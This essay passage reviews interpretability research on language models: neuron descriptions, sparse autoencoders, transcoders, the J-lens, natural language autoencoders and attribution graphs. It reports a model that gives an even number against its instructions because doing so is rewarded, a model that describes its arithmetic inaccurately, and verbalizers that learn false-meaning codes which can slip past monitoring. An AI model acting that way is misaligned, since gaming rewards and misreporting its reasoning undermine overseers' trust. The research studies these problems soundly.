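Cammarata's optimism combines three claims that need different evidence: people can describe what makes neurons fire strongly, weak firings matter little, and readable neurons will let people understand whole computations. On 10 November, his colleagues at Goodfire published evidence on the first two claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described its neurons with the help of AI agents.

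Tigges and colleagues first traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They then grouped each neuron's firings into modes by their role in the computation, because texts that look unrelated may activate a neuron through the same connections and for the same purpose. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. But they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes.

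In the detection test, a second model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy. If the neuron fires for Colorado, even the vague description "American places" would separate most of its passages from random ones about cooking or football. To show that "Colorado" is the better label, the test would have to include passages about Utah and Wyoming.

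High accuracy also means less when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the second model's predictions are right for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The model correctly identifies 95 of the 100 but also wrongly picks 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would activate the neuron. An engineer could still use the description to understand the neuron, but not as a replacement for it.

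The simulation test is more demanding because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and measured how much of the added error they could undo with activations simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, they undid 73% of the error that the best possible simulation would have undone. For example, if ablation raised the model's error by 10 units and the best possible simulation would undo 8 of them, theirs would undo about 5.8 and leave 4.2. The test improves on what was done in 2023 because it gives the most weight to the activations that most affect the model's predictions.

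Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only listed the most activating passages would have been little help in writing such texts.

However, a description may hold for ordinary text and fail elsewhere. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but asks which prompts and documents it relied on. People want interpretability largely because models can behave unexpectedly in new situations. The post therefore proposes tests on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to make a model break its rules. It also asks whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

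### What a neuron adds to the output

The 2023 project and the detection test both concern what makes a neuron fire. A neuron's effect can be easier to describe. When it fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, whatever made it fire. An activation of 3 adds three times the vector, and an activation of −2 subtracts twice the vector.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce the word "John" both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by what makes it fire, and an automated description of its triggers doesn't mention "John", but its output has the same simple effect in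 both cases.

This neuron works through its negative activations. Its fixed vector pushes the output away from "John", so a negative activation pushes the output towards "John". An auditor who looked only at positive activations would have missed what the neuron does.

A fixed vector could still point partly towards "John" and partly towards "umbrella", and then the neuron would promote both every time it fired. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The estimate is for individual firings, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a research programme at Anthropic, and it is still the best evidence from outside Goodfire that neurons are more orderly than people thought.

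Shone and Dunlap's other experiments address two further reasons for distrusting neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had worried that the same direction might mean different things in different layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons across layers. Shone and Dunlap also confirmed an earlier finding that models spread the recall of a fact over many neurons, since one usually has to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

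Knowing a neuron's effect on the model's output is only half of what someone needs to justify a prediction. If a neuron pushed the model towards "John", that explains part of why the model said "John", but it gives no reason to believe the answer. A good reason would have to come from whatever made the neuron fire, such as the model recognising the name of a password cracker.

### Do weak firings matter?

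The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues work best for the highest and lowest 3% or so of a neuron's activations. If the activations in between also influenced the output, a description of the strong activations would leave out much of what the neuron does. *Curve Detectors* made a strong case that InceptionV1's curve neurons have the same meaning when they respond strongly as when they respond weakly, for example to edges or angles. Nobody has shown this for language-model neurons in general.

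Tigges and colleagues instead tested whether a model could do without the weak firings. Their model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss were 2, a 2.9% rise would bring it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%, a modest effect for removing so much.

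But a small average increase in loss can include serious damage to a few predictions. The loss would also rise from 2 to 2.058 if the model predicted 99 of every 100 tokens as well as before but gave the correct token about 330 times less probability in the remaining case. If that token were the name of a drug or the word "not", the weak activations would matter a great deal. Tigges and colleagues' figure alone doesn't show how evenly the damage was spread.

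*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The post appeared on 28 November under a pseudonym, nobody seems to have reviewed it, and its results are less secure than those of named researchers who have published their methods in detail. But its criticism of the 92.2% figure is easy to follow. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert that runs for every token, and they left it untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

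In the four families of ordinary models that inneratom-ai tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the loss within the same limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the other three families, the number grew by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. If these results hold up, larger models use their neurons more selectively, but people still have more neurons to understand.

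### From readable neurons to whole computations

Nanda calls the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to *IBTimes UK*. Hindustan Times reports that his main worry is that even if people understand some of what a neuron does, they cannot easily guarantee that they have found everything. For example, a neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but it might have a different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Head Topics adds that Nanda wants explanations of how neurons combine into circuits.

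Small gaps in understanding can add up. Suppose a prediction depends on 100 neuron poles and people understand 97% of all poles, in line with Cammarata's audit. If the 100 were a random selection, people wouldn't understand about three of them, and they would have only about a 5% chance of understanding them all. The three might be unimportant, but someone would have to ablate them to find out.

Cammarata gives a reason to expect the opposite. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits what its neighbours can be. A mysterious neuron that takes input from known neurons and sends output to other known neurons has few possible jobs left. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, such as those involved in deception. He calls it highly speculative to suggest that this might be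 most of what interpretability needs. Dean Ball of OpenAI greeted the essay enthusiastically, but he cautions in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them.

For some narrow tasks, researchers have explained a language model's behaviour in terms of individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control this behaviour. They also studied questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried out separate steps, such as finding the state for a given city, and the researchers could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons' activations.

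A hundred neurons are enough to control the choice between "is" and "are", whereas inneratom-ai's count of 286,000 for a single token is the number a model needs to keep nearly all of its predictive ability, including everything it has learned about which words are likely. Someone asking why a model gave one answer rather than another may need only the hundred. To rule out other influences on the answer, they would also have to check the neurons outside the circuit.

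## How are readable features extracted from dense activations?

If a network mixes several features into each neuron, researchers have to separate them before anyone can read them. After 2023, most researchers did this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Newer methods decompose the network's weights, look for directions that lead to particular words, or train a language model to describe an activation in English. All of these methods produce readable output, so the hard part is checking whether it describes the network accurately.

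### One vector through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *x* from one layer, turns it into a much longer list *f* that is mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each hidden unit, or latent, measures how far *x* lies along some direction and adds a bias, which is usually negative, so that ReLU turns weak matches into zero. The second line is the decoder. It gives each latent a direction of its own, multiplies that direction by the latent's activation, and adds up the results. The decoder's directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

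L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the latents' total activation. Researchers choose λ, which sets the strength of this penalty, but they don't specify which features the autoencoder should learn.

Suppose a picture of a dog in a car gives the activation (0.3, 3, 3.3). The dictionary contains the earlier directions for fur, wheels and water, each divided by 3 to give it length 1. It also contains a fourth direction for night. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every encoder bias is −0.3, and the decoder has no bias.

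| Latent | Direction | *x* along this direction | Latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | (2, 2, 1)/3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| wheels | (−2, 1, 2)/3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| water | (1, −2, 2)/3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| night | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.22 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3.0 times the fur direction plus 2.7 times the wheels direction, or (0.2, 2.9, 2.8). The remainder, (0.1, 0.1, 0.5), accounts for only about 1.4% of the activation's squared length, but it contains everything the activation encoded about water.

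The fur and wheels latents are also 0.3 too weak because of the penalty. If a feature has strength *a* and its direction is perpendicular to the others, the value of *f* that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. With λ at 0.6, training therefore underestimates the strength of each such feature by 0.3, or drops the feature if its strength is below 0.3.

Later variants avoid this. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values. With *k* = 2 and no biases, it would keep fur at 3.3 and wheels at 3.0, so only water would be missing and the squared error would fall from 0.27 to 0.09. But it uses *k* latents for every input, whether a blank wall or a crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so only the average number per input is fixed. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and leaves the others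 unchanged.

### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a small one-layer transformer and rewrote the activations of its 512 neurons in terms of more than 4,000 features. One neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The features included separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. The median feature scored 12 out of 14 in the blinded rating, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

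A year later, Anthropic found the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, by training dictionaries of up to 34 million features on it. The model in the earlier work was tiny, and Anthropic has long since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but often alongside newer tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for describing activations in words and used sparse autoencoder features to check the descriptions. It also noted that such dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict.

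### How features get their names

Training learns a direction for each latent but doesn't label it, so researchers name a latent by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Since a dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents or more, researchers usually have a language model read these passages and write a short description.

They then test whether a second model can use the description to predict where the latent fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe three such tests, called detection, simulation and fuzzing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Detection and simulation resemble the tests that Tigges and colleagues used for neurons. Heap and colleagues mostly relied on fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulation. In fuzzing, researchers highlight some tokens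 in each passage, and the second model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

A vague description is less likely to pass this test than to pass a detection test with random text. If a latent fires on the names of rivers, the model has to accept "Rhine" but reject "Basel" in "The Rhine flows past Basel", and the description "geography" wouldn't help much.

A good score shows that a description predicts when the latent fires, but it is weak evidence of what the latent does. In the 2023 study, one feature was automatically described as firing on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. The feature also raised the network's scores for "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering" as the next word, so a better name might be "a materials science term comes next". Researchers can check this name by strengthening the feature and seeing whether such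 words become more likely.

### Features that split and merge

The same dictionary had hundreds of features for "the", including separate ones for its use in physics and mathematics text. The researchers found that larger dictionaries described the same layer in more detail. This would be harmless if every fine-grained feature were just a part of a coarser one.

The training objective can also create features that the network doesn't have. Suppose many pictures show dogs in cars, with fur and wheels each at strength 3. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 6. One latent pointing halfway between the two directions could reconstruct the same activation with a value of 4.24, so the penalty would be about 30% lower. Under TopK, it would use one of the k active latents instead of two. If the autoencoder has latents to spare, training therefore favors a "dog in a car" latent, even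 if the network handles fur and wheels separately.

The fur latent can then be zero for a dog in a car. Researchers call this feature absorption. In one of Google's Gemma models, they found a latent that fired for words beginning with S but not for "short", which had its own latent. On an X-ray, a latent for the scanner mark might be inactive because another latent covers "scanner mark with a pale patch". A doctor who checked only the first latent would wrongly conclude that the mark was absent.

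When a dictionary is too small, features that often occur together tend to merge into one latent. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the dictionary size they choose, and also on chance. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

One fix is to nest several dictionaries inside each other so that, for example, the first thousand latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. General features like "fur" then have to activate for dogs in cars as well. Researchers who already know which property they want can skip the dictionary and train a linear probe for it, but a probe can't discover a property that nobody has thought of.

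### What the reconstruction leaves out

To find out whether the remainder matters, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. They often compare the resulting rise in loss with the rise from replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose the model's loss is 2 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 10 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss only 2.5% as much as the zeros do, but wiping out a whole layer's activation is a very low standard for comparison. The rise from 2 to 2.2 still lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 11.1%.

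In 2024, researchers at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. Using the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. By this measure, the autoencoder lost much of what makes GPT-4 better than a considerably weaker model.

Defenders can reply that an explanation may include the remainder explicitly, as the X-ray example did, though someone then has to check each prediction separately. Larger dictionaries also leave smaller remainders, but they split features more.

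### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders much the same randomisation test that some saliency maps had failed. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model, some with newly drawn weights and some with the weights from before training. They trained a TopK autoencoder at various layers of each version, with 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions and 32 active at a time. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 latents from each autoencoder.

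The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings and overlapped in the largest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell close to chance. This suggests that the scores can be used to distinguish meaningful text from noise, but they don't show whether a network has been trained.

An autoencoder trained on a network with random weights can have latents that are easy to describe. The network receives the same vector for every occurrence of "cat" and transforms it in a consistent way, so the autoencoder can find a direction for "cat". The description "fires on the word 'cat'" is correct and scores well, though the network has learned nothing about cats.

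Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in random models it generally stayed low. But the noise control also had high entropy, so a widely spread latent is evidence of learning only if its description also predicts when it fires.

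Another control leaves the network unchanged and weakens the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values. When small classifiers used five latents to recognise concepts, the results differed by only 3 to 8%. A version that allowed small adjustments to random decoder directions reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained one, and sometimes better. Good results on these measures are therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has discovered the network's own directions.

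Heap and colleagues point out that a random network also performs a simple computation, which preserves some of the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder may describe this computation faithfully. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They recommend running the random control routinely. The scores remain useful for discarding bad descriptions, but someone who wants to rely on a feature in an explanation also needs to intervene on it.

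### Imitating what a layer does

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network, but it doesn't explain how the next layer uses it. Transcoders try to fill this gap. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output as the layer, using a large number of latents of which only a few are active at a time. Its formulas are the same as an autoencoder's, but the error term compares its result with what the MLP produced:

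L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Researchers can then replace the layer with its transcoder and follow the connections between features. If feature A in one layer writes the direction (1, 2) to the residual stream and feature B in a later layer reads the stream with the weights (3, −1), each unit of A adds

1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1

to B's total. Apart from the rescaling between layers, this direct effect is the same for every input, so researchers can read it off the weights. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of several later ones. This avoids long chains in which the same feature is merely copied from layer to layer.

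Transcoders share most of the weaknesses of autoencoders, including splitting and a remainder. A transcoder may also produce the right output by steps the original layer does not use. Researchers therefore need to test its predictions in the original model, where they can subtract a feature's contribution and check whether the later activations and the answer change as predicted. Transcoders also imitate only the MLPs and leave the attention layers unchanged.

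### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which determine everything the network does. It splits them into simple components that add up to the original weights, and looks for a split in which any one input needs only a few components. Suppose a layer turns *x₁* and *x₂* into

first output = x₁ + x₂

second output = x₁ − x₂

We could give each output its own component. The input (2, 2) produces outputs 4 and 0, so only the first component contributes. Or we could give each input its own component. The first would add *x₁* to both outputs, and the second would add *x₂* to the first output and subtract it from the second. Then (2, 2) uses both components, but (2, 0) uses only one, whereas it would use two under the first split. Both splits add up to the same weights. Which one is simpler depends on the inputs the layer usually receives.

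In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reduce this ambiguity by tying every component to the activation features it reads or writes. They applied the method to Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, and recovered mechanisms from a well-known circuit that completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents another method, VPD, which its developers consider the first of its kind to work beyond toy models. They used it to trace circuits, as others had done with cross-layer transcoders, but VPD also splits attention layers into parts with specialised functions. They expect larger models to reveal new problems and require further improvements.

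Components of the model's own weights are harder to dismiss as artifacts of a second network, but researchers can still mislabel them. To test an explanation, they could remove all the supposedly irrelevant components at once and see whether the answer stays the same. Removing them one at a time would miss components that can take over for each other. Researchers should also edit a component that supposedly matters and check that the model changes as predicted, without many other changes.

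### Directions that lead to words

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to examine neurons, needs no naming step because it has one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, constructed it by measuring how small changes in the residual stream affect what the model may say, either immediately or later. For layer ℓ they computed

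J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at position *t* in the text, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. If increasing one number in the stream by 0.1 raises a number in the final vector by 0.3 in one prompt and 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts because the slopes from a single prompt would depend on what the model was doing in that prompt. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the model's usual readout to get a ranked list of tokens.

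The older logit lens applies the readout directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates. This works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in early ones. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps that led to it.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but the J-lens shows it in Claude's middle layers. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing the spider pattern with the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. If the two directions are perpendicular and an activation has strength 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the swap changes these strengths to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

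The test is more convincing than pushing up the word "rugby" and seeing the model say "rugby". Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on words, so they were bound to find some effect of that kind. In the spider example, the model has to use the swapped word to change its answer from 8 to 6, since the word is not itself the answer. Similarly, the same swap from France to China changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

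The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They defined the J-space as everything that a small number of J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, can produce together. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace it with another item from the same category. Each percentage is the share of trials in which the replacement reached the model's five most likely answers:

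| What the researchers swapped | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| the part of the concept's representation inside the J-space | 59% |
| the part outside the J-space | 5% |

Only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's representation was inside the J-space. The part outside it had a small effect, which vanished when the researchers prevented that part from affecting the J-space in later layers.

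A correct J-lens reading may still have nothing to do with a particular output. In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. To show that a word in the J-lens helped cause an answer, researchers therefore have to make the swap for that prompt and task.

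The J-lens is also limited to concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token, although the researchers have worked on extending it to longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, and *J-Space*, an introduction to the method on Hugging Face, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has them.

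### Describing an activation in English

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

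‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

When the researchers started with unmodified copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to good reconstructions. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

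In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Tuesday" whenever the activation encodes Friday, and vice versa. The reconstructor learns the swap and rebuilds every activation perfectly from false descriptions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds early evidence for this gap in work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

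Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so it's unlikely that much information was hidden in the exact wording. But a code that relies on false meanings could go undetected, because a translator would still turn the false "Tuesday" into "mardi".

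Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, reconstruction came to depend on false statements. He exposed the codes with a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. With it, the share of statements in the coded positions that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

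Dingeto found a different problem in a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with a false alternative, and only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The real share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, the reconstruction evidently depended mostly on the gist of the descriptions. Dingeto thinks that most of the missing details were not in the activation.

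### When can one believe a description?

Anyone can check claims about a text by reading it. Given a passage about Korean historical records, Claude Opus 4.6's NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than such details, and that claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. On average, removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

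Even a true claim may not come from the activation, because the verbalizer is a language model and can guess from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods of this type by training the target model on facts the verbalizer did not know. It reports that verbalizers may fail when the answer can't be found from the input text alone. If so, we learn little from the description that we couldn't learn by giving the text to another model.

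The claims that matter for explaining a prediction are about what the model is doing, and these are harder to check. One way to check them is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference between these reconstructions to the model's activation.

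This worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house", though some were rather odd. But the edit could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that it would be rewarded for an even one, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit did not contain the words of the answer. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the original effect through Anthropic's public interface.

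Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends confirming a finding with other methods before fully trusting it. The compute required is another obstacle, because the NLA has to write hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

Researchers have also tried to make the descriptions more truthful. Dingeto retrained the target model itself so that simple linear probes could read chosen content from its activations. In a model with 160 million parameters, this raised how often an independent probe ranked a true claim above a false one from 82% to 96%. But researchers must choose the content in advance, and few companies will want to retrain a large model to make it easier to audit.

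Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, left the target model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged. They supplied the verbalizer with activations from many layers and from earlier in the text. In a short final phase of training, a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which substantially increased the share of checkable claims that were accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily qualified, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

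More training did not always help either. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 steps, but the descriptions later became worse at revealing how the model did mathematics or when a book was written, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Details that are useful to an auditor may do little to help rebuild an activation.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to measuring whether an NLA's description gives the reason behind a prediction. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, a judge decided from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. They checked the judge's decision by removing the mark and asking the question again. After early gains, neither longer training nor the new methods improved the results on this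 test. They suspect that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

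## What have explanations by internal features shown so far?

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or Dallas and Austin may have appeared together so often in its training data that it went directly from one to the other. Both routes give the right answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model to find out.

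### From Dallas to Austin

They used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had developed the method on an 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing*. It starts with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Because it doesn't reproduce the activations exactly, the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed.

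Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. For a feature that makes the model say "Austin", the sum might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Contribution to "say Austin" |
|---|---|
| Texas | 2.4 |
| say a capital | 1.5 |
| Dallas, directly | 0.6 |
| error nodes | 0.5 |
| total | 5.0 |

The researchers do the same for the Texas feature and work backwards until they reach the words of the prompt. They then delete the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.

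The real graph contained both routes. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin", and a shortcut also led from Dallas straight to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it against Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group instead, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

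This kind of suppression goes further than an ablation, and pushing features that far could disrupt an answer for reasons unrelated to what the features represent. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", noted which California features were active, and substituted them for the Texas features in the original run. Claude answered "Sacramento". Disruption alone would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

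This is about as good as explanations of single outputs get. The labels correctly predicted the effects of the swaps, the model used the features, and the reason is sound, since Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin. The weak point is coverage, because the swap shows that the Texas route can determine the answer but not how much it contributed when nobody intervened. In the invented example, removing Texas would leave 2.6 of the 5.0, which might still be enough for "Austin".

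The finding doesn't depend on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, or on its transcoder. Arora and colleagues found neurons for the intermediate state in a different language model without training a dictionary. The J-lens experiment applied the same logic to a newer Claude model, where replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

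Lindsey and colleagues also studied the couplet that other researchers later used to test natural language autoencoders. The first line ends in "grab it", and Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

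When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from another poem, which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. Claude usually adapted the rest of the line as well. For example, in a poem about shelves of books, it described pages that hop like a rabbit. One published example of a "rabbit" injection ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature encodes the animal as well as the word.

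Suppressing the features shows that the model relied on them for this couplet, and injecting them shows that they can determine a line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word the model planned. The graphs don't show which, so failing to find a plan in a poem doesn't prove that there was none.

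A prediction also differs from a rhyme because it is a claim about the world, which people need a reason to believe. It therefore matters a great deal whether the cause of a prediction is a good reason to believe it.

### Causes that are bad reasons

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. The graph shows that one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens.

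This method works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. If the explanation is right, the model's wrong answers to such sums should often be off by exactly ten. No one would have expected this from the correct answer or from the model's own account.

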